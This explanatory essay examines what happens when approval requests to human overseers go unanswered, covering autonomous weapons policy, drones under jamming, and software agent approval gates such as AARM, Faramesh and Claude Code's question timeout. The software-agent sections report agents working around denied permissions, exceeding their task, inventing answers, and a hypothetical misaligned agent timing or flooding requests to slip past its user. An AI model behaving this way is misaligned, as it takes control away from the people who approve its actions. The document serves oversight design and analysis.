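| Returns to base | Yes, to a fallback goal | Allowed but not required | Allowed but not required |

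The review's value as a safeguard is hard to judge. Human Rights Watch quotes a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In January 2023 an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

The 2023 directive also drops the explicit duty to design for a lost link. The 2012 clause governed what the weapon would do, whereas the 2023 definition depends on what its designers intend. If a fault made a weapon choose a new target after losing contact, only the general duty to minimise failures would apply, not a specific prohibition. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, but it defines minimising as reducing the risk to "acceptable levels".

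Another change in wording seems to make the rules stricter. Both versions require a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander and operator intended, and the 2023 version also limits the area. If the weapon couldn't do this, the 2012 version required it to end the attack or "seek" more input from the operator before continuing. The 2023 version replaces "seek" with "obtain". Read literally, the old wording allowed a weapon to continue after requesting input and getting no reply, but the new wording requires it to receive the input first. The department may not have intended any difference, since requesting input serves little purpose if the weapon doesn't wait for a reply.

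For example, an operator might approve an attack on a missile launcher and allow 20 minutes and a radius of five kilometres. If the link fails after eight minutes, the weapon has 12 minutes left to complete the attack within that area. After that it must stop, because it can't obtain an extension. The time limit works as a timeout that starts when the operator approves the attack, not when the weapon sends a request.

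The 2023 version may be replaced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. A new version could restore the 2012 clause or loosen the rules further.

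### Defences that fire unless someone objects

Some air-defence systems, which the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons, follow a veto rule instead. They can select and attack targets by themselves, but an operator must be able to step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

The usual reason for the rule is lack of time. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second arrives 50 seconds after a radar detects it 35 kilometres away. If ten arrive together, an operator who has to approve each shot has five seconds for each. The directive therefore exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against urgent or overwhelming attacks. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, such as missiles and aircraft, rather than people.

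The people who switched on the missile defence authorised it to stop whatever attacks the base, so shooting down an incoming missile pursues an approved goal rather than changing it. The drone's operator approved an attack on only one column of tanks, so attacking a seventh tank would be a goal change.

The 2012 exemption applied where people were close to the weapon. Scharre explains that they had physical control over it and could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend a base remotely over a network or protect unmanned vehicles and vessels. In those cases the veto may depend on a communications link.

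The directive has no specific rule for what such a weapon should do if that link fails. However, the directive's definition of the weapon requires that operators be able to stop an attack even after a system failure, which jamming can cause. A weapon that kept firing when nobody could reach it would arguably not meet that definition. Making it cease fire when it loses the link would be the safest way to comply, but would leave the base undefended during an attack.

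### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has modes with different amounts of autonomy. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the jet was friendly, and the jet's equipment did not respond. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The missile therefore launched because a person decided to fire it, not because nobody had objected in time.

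Lost communications still contributed. The board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as one of several factors, meaning that the battery was working apart from the wider network, not that the computer was choosing when to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the full picture of the airspace. The board thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

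The crew had full control of their weapon but a poor link to the people who knew which aircraft were friendly. A rule about what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator would not have helped, because the operator was present but lacked information.

On 2 April another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedure in the war was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also found weaknesses in how Patriot identified friendly aircraft and shared information with other systems. These findings are about Patriot's use in general, so they don't establish whether a person or the computer fired the missile that hit the F/A-18. They do suggest that a crew's power to object was a weaker safeguard than it appeared,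 since trust in automation can make people complacent, as it did in some of the laboratory experiments.

### When an opponent causes the silence

In most of the other cases, no answer arrives because of distance, a fault or a busy operator. In war, an opponent can block the answer deliberately by jamming the radio link. The opponent can then choose when the weapon falls back on its default behavior, and can predict what the weapon will do if they know that default.

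If a drone abandons its attack or returns to base when it loses the link, jamming protects the target. If it finishes the approved attack, jamming does not protect the target and prevents the operator from cancelling. If it chooses new targets, jamming leaves that choice to the software.

An opponent can exploit an air defence system by jamming its link to the operator. If the system needs consent for every shot, the opponent can attack while it holds fire. If it fires unless someone objects, nobody can veto a shot, and the opponent can send decoys to use up its missiles. Designers therefore need to choose a default they could accept even if an opponent triggered it at the worst moment.

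Keeping the default secret might help, since an opponent can't exploit a default it doesn't know. But friendly troops near an armed drone need to predict its behaviour at least as much as civil air traffic controllers do. An opponent can also learn the default by jamming a few drones and watching them.

### Finishing an attack without a link

Jamming in Ukraine has made lost contact a practical problem. According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and their one critical weakness is that they depend on a continuous link to an operator. Electronic warfare, terrain or distance can cut that link, and most of these drones then crash or drift off course. Crashing is in effect the default for a cheap drone, though nobody chose it as a safe response.

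One remedy is to let the drone complete the last part of the attack alone. The operator selects a target on the video feed, and software tracks it and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails on the way. Such a drone can still count as semi-autonomous under the US directive, because the definition includes guidance that homes in on a target an operator has selected. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine.

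It is less clear whether either side has let drones find and choose their own targets. CSIS states that nobody has fielded full autonomy of this kind and that Russia has come closest, with its V2U drone. Later in the same paper, CSIS states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The first statement is more specific and fits better with the routine functions that CSIS describes.

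The military case for letting a weapon finish its attack without a link is that the operator has already made the decision. Otherwise the enemy could overrule that decision by jamming the link, and the people the attack was meant to protect would suffer. Beyond Ukraine, an article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as US forces prepare for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It also argues that the important human judgement comes before deployment, when a person authorises the use of force.

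The objection is that facts can change after that judgement. A vehicle may turn out to be an ambulance, or civilians may walk into the area. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An operator without a link can't see the change or call off the attack.

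This disagreement also lies behind a dispute over the words "judgment" and "control" in the directive. The 2023 version still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it removed several references to "control". An official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that this was for technical accuracy. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An operator who exercises judgement before launch has no control once the link is lost. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement, but the bill doesn't detail what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

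Suppose operators approve 1,000 drone attacks and would later want to cancel 2% of them, and that jamming cuts the link in 60% of cases. If the drones stop when they lose the link, jamming prevents 588 attacks that the operators still wanted. If the drones carry on, those 588 attacks go ahead, but so do 12 that the operators would have cancelled. Which outcome is worse depends on what the 588 attacks would have achieved and whom the 12 would hit.

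The 2% depends heavily on how long the drone flies after the operator's last look. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, but it usually lands within a minute or two. An operator who selects a tank ten seconds before impact will rarely have a reason to cancel, but the scene may be very different after a drone has searched for its target for 40 minutes without a link. The case for finishing the attack is strong in the last few seconds and weakens as the flight gets longer. A short time limit on flying without a link would keep most of the military benefit if jamming usually cuts the link close to the target.

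Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but while it holds, the operator can see the target and turn the drone away until just before impact.

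## Software agents waiting at an approval prompt

A software agent can usually wait for an answer with little harm, whereas a robotaxi that waits can block a street and a submerged vehicle that waits runs down its battery. The agents in this section use a language model, a program that generates text, to decide what to do on a computer. Suppose a developer asks one to speed up a monthly sales report and then goes home. An hour later, the agent proposes deleting an old database table, and its settings require approval for deletions.

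The model can't delete anything by itself. It writes a request to use a tool, such as a database command, and ordinary software around the model carries the request out. An approval prompt interrupts this process:

1. The model proposes a step, naming the tool and the details.
2. The surrounding software checks the proposal against its rules, which might flag certain commands, destinations or levels of risk.
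3. If a rule flags the step, the software suspends it and notifies a person.
4. If the person answers, the software carries out or refuses the step and gives the model the result.
5. If nobody answers, the software can keep waiting, refuse the step, end the run or go ahead anyway.

The model doesn't have to run during the wait, so the software can save the conversation on Friday and resume it on Monday. The main risk is that the proposal goes out of date, for example because a colleague may have started using the table by Monday.

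### Approving a step and approving a goal

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve or reject individual operations. A request to delete the table is of this kind, because the agent needs approval for an action while its goal is still a faster report.

The agent might instead decide that the company's login code is badly written and start rewriting it. That would be a new goal, but the developer would see only a series of prompts to approve file edits, each of which might look reasonable.

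An agent can gradually move away from what the user asked for, which Errico (2026) calls intent drift in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run. In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client's account, reads the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, researches the competitor and ends up accessing confidential strategy documents. The user never gets a chance to refuse the change of goal because the agent never asks for approval.

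AARM deliberately controls actions rather than goals. Errico argues that nobody can reliably inspect a model's reasoning, whereas an action is concrete and has to pass through a tool. This is a good reason to put the barrier at the tool call, where it can stop a forbidden action whatever the agent's goal. But it can't directly enforce a rule that the agent must ask before adopting a new goal.

The closest AARM comes is an optional measure of how far an action has strayed from the user's request:

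d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

Here r₀ is the original request and aₙ is the current action. The function "embed" turns a text into a list of numbers that represents a direction, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions match, which makes the distance 0. In one example, an agent asked to summarise sales for the company's leaders tries to email customer data to an outside partner. That action's distance from the request is 0.72. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the software can suspend the action, ask a person or refuse.

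Errico sets no universal threshold, and a goal change that stays on the same subject could be hard to detect. For example, "refund this customer" and "refund every customer" are probably close together by this measure. Wang and colleagues found no product among the 21 that checked later actions against the user's original request.

Reviewing an agent's plan comes closer to approving its goal than signing off individual actions does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who reviews the agent's plan and can ask for changes. At level 4 the user is an approver, who signs off consequential actions and sees the plan only for information. An agent that moves from level 3 to level 4 still asks for permission, but the user loses the best opportunity to object to its goal. Even at level 3, approving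 the initial plan helps only if the agent must ask again before departing from it.

Some broader proposals could support approval of goals. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) include the objective among the things to be governed, and ask who has the authority to request, approve, delegate or revoke. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) applies policies to an agent's planning as well as its tool use, and a policy can require human approval. An organisation could use either design to require consent for a new objective, but would still have to define what counts as one.

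### What three designs do with an unanswered request

AARM is a specification with no tests. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) specifies a similar checkpoint and tests a prototype. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a way to design the tools themselves and use it in a commercial system for managing work orders. All three deal with actions.

| Design | During the wait | After a yes | If nobody answers |
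|---|---|---|---|
| AARM (Errico) | Steps that depend on a deferred step also wait, and others should continue | The step runs | Denial is recommended for requests to a person and is the required default for deferred steps |
| Faramesh (Fatmi) | The step stays suspended | The software evaluates the step again | A timeout can end the wait, but the step runs only with an explicit permit |
| Agent-First (Pan and Hou) | The agent can do other work | The saved step resumes | The procedure covers only approval and refusal |

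AARM distinguishes asking a person from deferring a step. The software defers when it can't reach a confident decision, for example because a rule depends on missing information or two rules of equal priority conflict. When a deferral times out, the software must deny the step by default and may never allow it.

When an approval request to a person times out, AARM recommends denial but does not require it. It does require the step to stay blocked until an approval decision arrives. Together, the two provisions seem to let a product keep waiting or try a second approver, but not proceed without an answer. An explicit ban on proceeding by default, like the one for deferrals, would be clearer.

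Faramesh also denies an action if a failure or timeout prevents the software from reaching a decision. However, Fatmi leaves the content of the policies to whoever writes them, and nothing in the design appears to rule out a policy that permits small refunds after an hour without an answer. The software would then record an explicit permit, even though no person had agreed.

Pan and Hou's procedure has no step for an unanswered approval request, although they argue that no valid task can stall permanently because every unfinished state has a way out. Once the agent has previewed a high-risk action, it can't carry it out until somebody approves it. Unless the designer counts silence as a failure, the request could wait forever, as requests did in the first version of the office agent Friday. The wait would do less harm under Pan and Hou's procedure, because the agent can work on other tasks.

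AARM also limits how many deferred steps can build up. Once a session reaches the limit, the software denies further actions. This prevents the kind of backlog that held up the robotaxis, but it also blocks some actions that might have been harmless.

### What a late yes should do

Faramesh treats human approval as new information rather than direct authorisation of an action. The software adds the approval to its record of the current situation, then evaluates the action again. If a developer approves a deletion on Monday but the company banned deletions over the weekend, the software blocks the deletion.

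Pan and Hou's software instead saves the details of the request and resumes from exactly that point, so the agent carries out what the person approved and can't substitute a different table. However, the approval may no longer make sense by the time the agent resumes.

A designer can have both protections. Faramesh ties each decision to a digital fingerprint of the exact action, so the second check applies to the same action that the person saw. But the check can use only the information the software has. If nobody has recorded that a colleague now needs the table, the software will still permit the deletion.

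### What the tests measured

Fatmi tested the prototype on one workstation. It denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop. When 500 copies of the same request were waiting for one approval, all received the same answer, half of them within about two milliseconds of its arrival. A person would therefore have to answer a repeated request only once.

The reported coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation is harder to reconcile with Fatmi's claim that agents cannot bypass the checkpoint. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not execute without a valid permit, so about seven attempts in 10,000 did execute without one. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, and in a separate set of bypass attempts, none succeeded.

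Pan and Hou compared their tools with conventional ones on 50 tasks. The agent succeeded at 88% of tasks and needed human intervention in 6% with the new tools, compared with 64% and 22% with the conventional ones. These figures show that better tools can reduce the need for help, but they don't measure how long approvals took. Over four weeks of commercial use, the system handled 1,247 operations that could change data and wrongly raised the risk level of 23. High-risk operations need approval, so such a mistake can create an unnecessary request.

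Like the earlier test of an approval gate for physical machines, the Faramesh tests cover the software and not how real users respond.

### After the software refuses

A refusal at the timeout blocks one step, but the agent still has its goal. The model takes the refusal as input and selects the next step. If the refused step was deleting a table, the agent might report the problem and stop, or it might empty the table instead, which would destroy the same data.

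Errico describes agents that respond to a denied permission by looking for other credentials instead of telling the user. A workaround can also be harmless. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 4 agent needs the user's key for an analysis tool and, if the user doesn't provide one, changes the analysis to avoid the tool. The rules therefore need to cover the result as well as the command, since a rule against deleting tables isn't much use if the agent can empty them.

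The software should also tell the agent whether a person refused or nobody answered. A refusal is a judgement about the proposal, so the agent should drop the proposal. After a timeout, the agent could reasonably ask again in the morning. Pan and Hou's software gives the agent the approver's reasons for a refusal, which helps it tell a rejected idea from one that needs a small change.

### When nobody is at the keyboard

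Nobody will be there to answer approval prompts during an overnight run, so the developer has to authorise actions in advance. Of the 21 products in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders or networks the agent may use, and 14 let them write policies.

Coding agents start with widely different restrictions. According to the survey, Aider has no sandbox (an enclosed area that limits what an agent can affect), while OpenAI's Codex runs in a container cut off from the network. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can write instructions in an ordinary text file, but Wang and colleagues point out that these depend on the model to follow them, unlike a boundary enforced by the surrounding software.

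The survey's count of 15 products includes any that ask for approval, regardless of what they do when no one answers. A product might deny the step, end the run, wait until morning or apply a rule. A user can find out which by giving the agent a harmless task that needs approval and leaving the prompt unanswered. The test is worth repeating in the mode used for unattended runs, where the default may be different.

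Strict defaults can lead users to approve requests without checking them. Wang and colleagues say that a single request to reorganise some login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. They compare this with browser security warnings, which users clicked past more than 90% of the time. Some products offer an "always allow" button, which turns one approval into a standing permission, and a developer who has twice found an overnight run stuck at a prompt has a good reason to press it.

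Permissions granted this way tend to accumulate, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way to both widen and narrow them. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which they attribute to overly broad permissions. A rule about unanswered prompts would have made little difference there, because the agent already had the access it needed.

### What models do when no reply comes

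The surrounding software can enforce a wait only for steps that it flags. If an agent messages a colleague with a question of its own, the model decides whether to wait for the reply.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a related situation in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They froze agents at difficult moments in their tasks, prompted a range of models for the next step, and had another model score each response from 0 to 2. In one group of tests, a simulated colleague has replied to the agent's message with a question that the agent lacks the information to answer.

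Passive waiting scores 0 in these tests because the colleague has already replied, so an agent that keeps waiting has missed the message. Inventing an answer also scores 0. Looking for the answer elsewhere scores 1. Under the scoring model's instructions, an agent gets a 2 only if it recognises that it can't answer, for example by reporting back to the person who set the task. In another group of tests, where the agent's previous action had no effect, an agent that notices this and deliberately waits can get a 2.

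Each model scored 0 on between 27% and 50% of the tests with a colleague's question, including 32% for GPT-4o and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the scoring model agreed with human raters only about 76% of the time. The figures combine missed replies, invented answers and tasks that the agent wrongly considered finished, so they don't measure how often a model would go ahead without permission.

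In one case, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a simulated chief technology officer to agree to take several code repositories offline for an inspection. When she asked how long it would last, the agent answered "1-2 weeks", which nothing in its instructions supported. If she had then approved, her consent would have been based on an estimate the agent made up.

In another case, an agent couldn't get the chat program to work and filled in a project plan with assumed roles and salaries instead of getting the information from colleagues as instructed. Zhang and colleagues also report that agents sometimes invent a missing reply and act on it, but their scores don't count this behaviour separately.

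MIRAGE-Bench therefore does not directly test an unanswered request, and neither do the tests of Faramesh and the Agent-First tools. Zhang and colleagues nearly had the material for such a test. To build the tests involving simulated coworkers, they ran an agent with the coworkers switched off, so its messages got no reply, and then wrote replies into the records. Asking models for the next step before adding those replies would show how many wait, stop or go ahead. A good test would also vary the length of the silence and whether the agent had been told that it needed approval.

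### Agents that benefit from inattention

Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit a disengaged user to gain autonomy. They suggest it might gradually persuade the user to approve risky actions, but they leave the question open and give no example of an agent doing this.

Such an agent's tactics would depend on the default. Under proceed-by-default, it could send its request at three in the morning, when the user is unlikely to answer, and act once the request times out. Under hold-by-default, it needs the user to approve without checking carefully, so it could ask for many harmless approvals until the user stops reading them, or describe a risky command in reassuring terms. Errico cites research showing that attackers can already manipulate approval prompts so that the user sees one thing and the agent does another. The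 surrounding software should therefore write the prompt's description from the actual command, not from the model's account of it.

Such an agent would be difficult to spot from the timing of its requests. Requests that arrive at night might come from a manipulative agent or from a well-behaved one on an overnight run. It would be easier to take the timing out of the agent's control. The software could hold requests that aren't urgent until the user is active again, and start the timeout only when the prompt appears on the user's screen.

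## How a timeout moves decisions from the operator to the agent

Only four of the eight kinds of agent send a request and wait for the answer. The other four follow rules that people set beforehand.

| Case | What the agent asks | Who answers | Waiting time | Default | Cost of waiting | Cost of a wrong change | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office agents | Mostly to take an action, such as moving a meeting; sometimes to change a goal | The agent's user | No limit, later 5 minutes | Hold, later proceed | Colleagues sit and wait | A cancelled meeting or an unwanted talk | Usually |
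| Laboratory vetoes | Mostly to take an action, such as marking a target | The participant | 10 to 40 seconds | Proceed | Tasks pile up | A wrong label or a wrong strike | A label, yes; a real strike, no |
| Drones | Nothing | The pilot, before take-off | 0.5 to 120 seconds of silence | Usually a fallback goal | Nobody supervises the flight | An abandoned mission or a crash | The mission, often; a crash, no |
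| Underwater vehicles | Nothing | Designers or pilots, before the mission | None for the Navy vehicle; hours or days for gliders | A goal change by rule, hold, or a fallback goal | Power, and sometimes danger | A lost survey or a lost vehicle | In open water, usually; under ice, perhaps not |
| Voyager spacecraft | Nothing | The ground team, in advance | Six weeks | A search for faulty hardware, then a fallback goal | Lost data | Lost contact | Perhaps not |
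| Robotaxis | To take an action, such as crossing a dark junction | Remote staff | No limit | Hold: stop and wait | Blocked streets and late ambulances | A collision | No |
| Armed drones under US policy | Nothing | The operator, before the link fails | Up to the time limit on the attack | Hold: no new targets | A missed target | Deaths | No |
| Software agents | To take an action, or how to do the task | The user | 60 seconds to no limit | Varies by product | A stalled job | Deleted data or unwanted code | With a backup |

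The longest wait, on the Voyager spacecraft, is about seven million times as long as the shortest, on a drone. But the length of the wait doesn't match how much harm a delay would do. For a few days in July 2026, the coding agent Claude Code allowed 60 seconds for answers to questions that could have waited all night, while Waymo's robotaxis had no time limit on questions they asked while stopped in traffic.

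Waiting also harms different people depending on the agent. A stalled coding job mainly hurts its user, who can change the settings, while a stationary robotaxi hurts the people behind it, who have no control over its settings.

If an agent asks for approval but proceeds by default when the request times out, it can end up making most of the decisions even though no one has changed the approval requirement.

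### Slower replies and more requests

Suppose a warehouse agent needs the manager's approval to drop or add a delivery target, but may go ahead after an hour without an answer. The manager replies in 15 minutes on average. By the exponential formula used for Electric Elves, about 2% of requests time out. If the manager takes on a second warehouse and the average reply time rises to 45 minutes, 26% time out. If it rises to two hours, 61% do. The agent then makes more of these changes without approval, even though the rule is the same and nobody has decided to give it more power.

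The same thing can happen if the company adds more agents while the manager works at the same speed. Suppose she can consider 20 requests a day. If the number she receives rises from 20 to 200, at least 90% go through without her. She still makes 20 decisions a day, so she may not notice. A longer timeout would help with slow replies, but in a lasting overload, waits would eventually exceed the new limit too.

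A short time limit is hardest on people who think before they answer. *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a post on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes an agent that sometimes asked up to ten questions at once. Some needed investigation, and the agent continued before the user had finished. The user couldn't recover the answers already written. One timer for ten questions leaves an average of a tenth of the time for each, so someone who clicked through without reading would have finished in time.

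### Who sets the default

A timeout often replaces the approval of someone who didn't choose it. According to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on a developer's analysis of the software, Anthropic added a 60-second timeout to Claude Code's questions in a version released on 1 July 2026. If the user hadn't answered by then, the software told the model to use its best judgement and proceed. The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, and the release notes didn't mention it. If the user had answered only some of a set of questions, the software submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest.

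The timer applied to questions such as whether to use a test system or the live one. It didn't apply to permission prompts, so it couldn't by itself approve a deletion. But some users had switched those prompts off or approved certain commands permanently, and for them such a question could be the last point at which the agent stopped before acting.

Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, said on the discussion site Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. Feedback inside the company was good, but he said users should have had to opt in to the change. He had built the question tool as a convenience, not a safety gate, though he realised that some users had come to treat it as an approval requirement.

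Anthropic soon changed the software so that questions wait for an answer unless the user turns on the timeout. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* adds that Claude Code reads this setting only from the user's own settings, not from shared project settings. This corrects the main fault, because the person who has to answer now chooses how long the agent waits.

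A designer can also limit the damage by restricting what can happen at a timeout. In the policy system that Raghav and colleagues propose, an agent might need approval to block a bank account permanently. The organisation chooses what happens at the timeout, but its only options are to terminate the request or hold it. A careless administrator could delay the work but couldn't make the system treat silence as approval.

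### Records that don't separate yes from silence

Cursor ended up with a proceed-by-default rule that nobody had chosen. Baillie (2026) reported in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that Cursor's agents sometimes received a message that the user had skipped their questions when the user had done nothing. In eight tests, the message took from 18 minutes to 3 hours and 17 minutes to arrive. On an earlier night it had taken 44 seconds. Once it arrived while Baillie was typing an answer.

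Cursor's staff confirmed the fault. When an idle connection dropped, the software treated the lack of a reply as an empty answer and reported it to the agent as a skip. The message was identical to the one for a real skip, so neither the agent nor somebody reading the transcript later could tell the difference. The reader would conclude that the user had chosen to leave the matter to the agent.

Baillie asked for a separate message for a timeout. The staff instead changed the software so that the question stays open when the connection drops. This fixes the agent's behaviour better, but a separate message would still be useful if another fault closed a question early.

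The same problem arises in any log that marks a change only as "authorised". A thousand such entries might represent a thousand answers, or 400 answers and 600 timeouts. An auditor would find full compliance either way and couldn't calculate the share decided by timeout. Errico's specification partly prevents this by requiring a second record when a deferred step is resolved or times out. The simplest protection is to log "no answer" as a separate outcome, along with the time the request appeared on a screen.

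### Who controls the moment of asking

An outsider who wants the timeout's default to take effect can block the approver's answer, as an enemy does by jamming a drone's link. If the approver is overloaded, sending extra requests would have much the same effect.

The agent can influence the outcome too, since it chooses when to ask and sometimes how long to wait. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, explains that in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the time limit is an optional field in the question. The model that writes the question can therefore also set the user's deadline. Mercer suggests telling the model to leave the field out, or using separate software to remove it before the question reaches the user. Using software is more reliable because the model can ignore an instruction.

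This matters even when the agent isn't manipulative, because hard questions in a long job often come up hours after the user has left.

### When people respond to delays by asking less

Decisions also move to the agent when hold-by-default works as written. The agent waits, the delay causes problems, and someone removes the need to ask. Waymo did this when it gave its cars advance authorisation for blacked-out regions, and the Claude Code timer started as a response to stalled jobs.

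People make this kind of repair because delays are easy to see. A car waiting for an answer blocks a street, and people complain the same day. A bad change that went through unanswered may come to light weeks later, with no obvious connection to the timeout. This isn't always so. According to nocode.tech, Anthropic reversed the 60-second default about two days after a user reported it.

An agent that asks for approval less often can be safer if people weren't reading its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that they aren't reading them, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic also had an outside firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall,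 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also benefits when its agents run for longer. Even so, the gap between the testers and auto mode is too large to dismiss. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. It returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

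Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A goal change is easier to spot in a plan, so an operator who wants to keep control of goals would benefit from giving up most of the small approvals and keeping the large ones, such as those for plans.

### Whether an advance choice keeps the operator in charge

People chose nearly all of these defaults, so one could argue that the agent never gains any authority. An operator who sets a one-hour timeout has already decided what should happen after an hour without an answer. By that argument, a change that goes through unanswered is as much the operator's decision as one they explicitly approve.

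This is a serious objection, because advance authorisation relies on the same reasoning and often works well. Whether it works in a particular case depends on whether the person who chose the default foresaw the situation, knew how often the default would run and could revise it.

The Voyagers' Backup Mission Load does well on all three. The team wrote it for the loss of a receiver, expected it to run only then, and kept revising it, so if it ever runs, the spacecraft will be carrying out the team's decision.

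Friday's five-minute limit is worse. The designers foresaw that users might not answer, and they could revise the rule, as they later did. But by their own estimates of reply times, almost every request about giving a talk would have timed out, leaving the decision to Friday. Someone who accepts a default for occasional missed messages hasn't agreed to let it decide nearly everything.

The Claude Code timer fails completely if the user is supposed to be the one choosing. Most users didn't know it existed, so they couldn't foresee its effects or revise it. An Anthropic engineer did make a deliberate choice, but an approval requirement reserves the decision for a particular person.

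An advance choice can also become outdated. The warehouse manager may have accepted the one-hour rule when 2% of requests timed out, but that is no evidence she would accept it at 61%. The company could keep the decision hers with little extra effort by having the agent go back to holding if more than, say, 5% of requests time out in a month, until she renews the rule.

### Silence as consent in law

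The best argument for proceed-by-default is that it makes slow approvers answer. Under hold-by-default, an official who ignores a request may lose nothing, while the delay hurts the person who sent it. If silence counts as approval, the official has to respond to prevent a bad result.

The European Union's Services Directive, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), uses the threat of automatic approval for permission that businesses need to offer services. Under Article 13(4), if an authority misses its deadline, "authorisation shall be deemed to have been granted". The authority can extend the deadline once, if the case is complex and it gives its reasons before the original period ends. Countries can make different arrangements where overriding reasons of public interest, including the interests of third parties, justify them. The European Union's official record lists the directive as in force.

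In this comparison, the operator is the authority and the agent is the applicant. ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, notes that most legal systems treat an authority's silence as a refusal in some cases and as a grant in others.

The Netherlands adopted a general procedure for automatic permits in 2009. The time limit is usually eight weeks unless a specific law sets another. *Remedies Against Administrative Silence in the Netherlands* (de Graaf, Hoogstra and Marseille, 2020) reports research from 2013 on how the procedure had worked. That research seems to be part of *Evaluatie van een drietal versnellingsinstrumenten uit de Awb*, a study of three measures against late decisions for the justice ministry's research centre (WODC).

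| What public bodies said | Share |
|---|---|
| Had never let an automatic permit arise | 38% |
| Had let one arise occasionally (1 to 10 times) | 53% |
| Had let one arise regularly (10 or more times) | 9% |
| Thought the rule had made decisions faster | 38% |
| Thought it had not | 62% |

A fine for late decisions was introduced at about the same time, and 33% of the officials asked said that it sped up procedures. That is only five percentage points fewer than said the same of silence as consent, although officials were much more reluctant to let an unwanted permit arise than to pay the fine, which could not exceed €1,442. These are opinions, and nobody seems to have measured the change in decision times. They suggest that silence as consent makes some approvers faster, but that a milder penalty may do almost as much without granting anything.

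Officials also found ways to meet the deadline without deciding any sooner. Some asked applicants to withdraw and resubmit, which restarted the deadline period. Others refused applications as the deadline approached, to be safe, and left applicants to object. A deadline can force an answer but can't ensure that it is carefully considered. Likewise, a busy operator under a proceed-by-default rule could reject every request just before the timeout, which would have the same result as a hold-by-default rule but take the operator more work.

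The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, recommended dropping automatic permits. It objected that nobody weighs the interests of the public or third parties when a permit is granted because the authority failed to respond. Lawmakers kept the rule but added safeguards. Standard conditions apply automatically, and the authority must announce the permit within two weeks. For six weeks after notifying the applicant, it can add conditions or revoke the permit to avoid serious harm to the public interest, but it must compensate the holder. Under the environmental licensing law that de Graaf and colleagues describe, the permit didn't take effect until the authority had announced it and the period for objections had ended.

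That delay gave neighbours and officials a second chance to stop the change, which is much more protection than a 60-second timer offers. But the period for objections began with the announcement, and an authority that was too slow to decide might also be slow to make the announcement.

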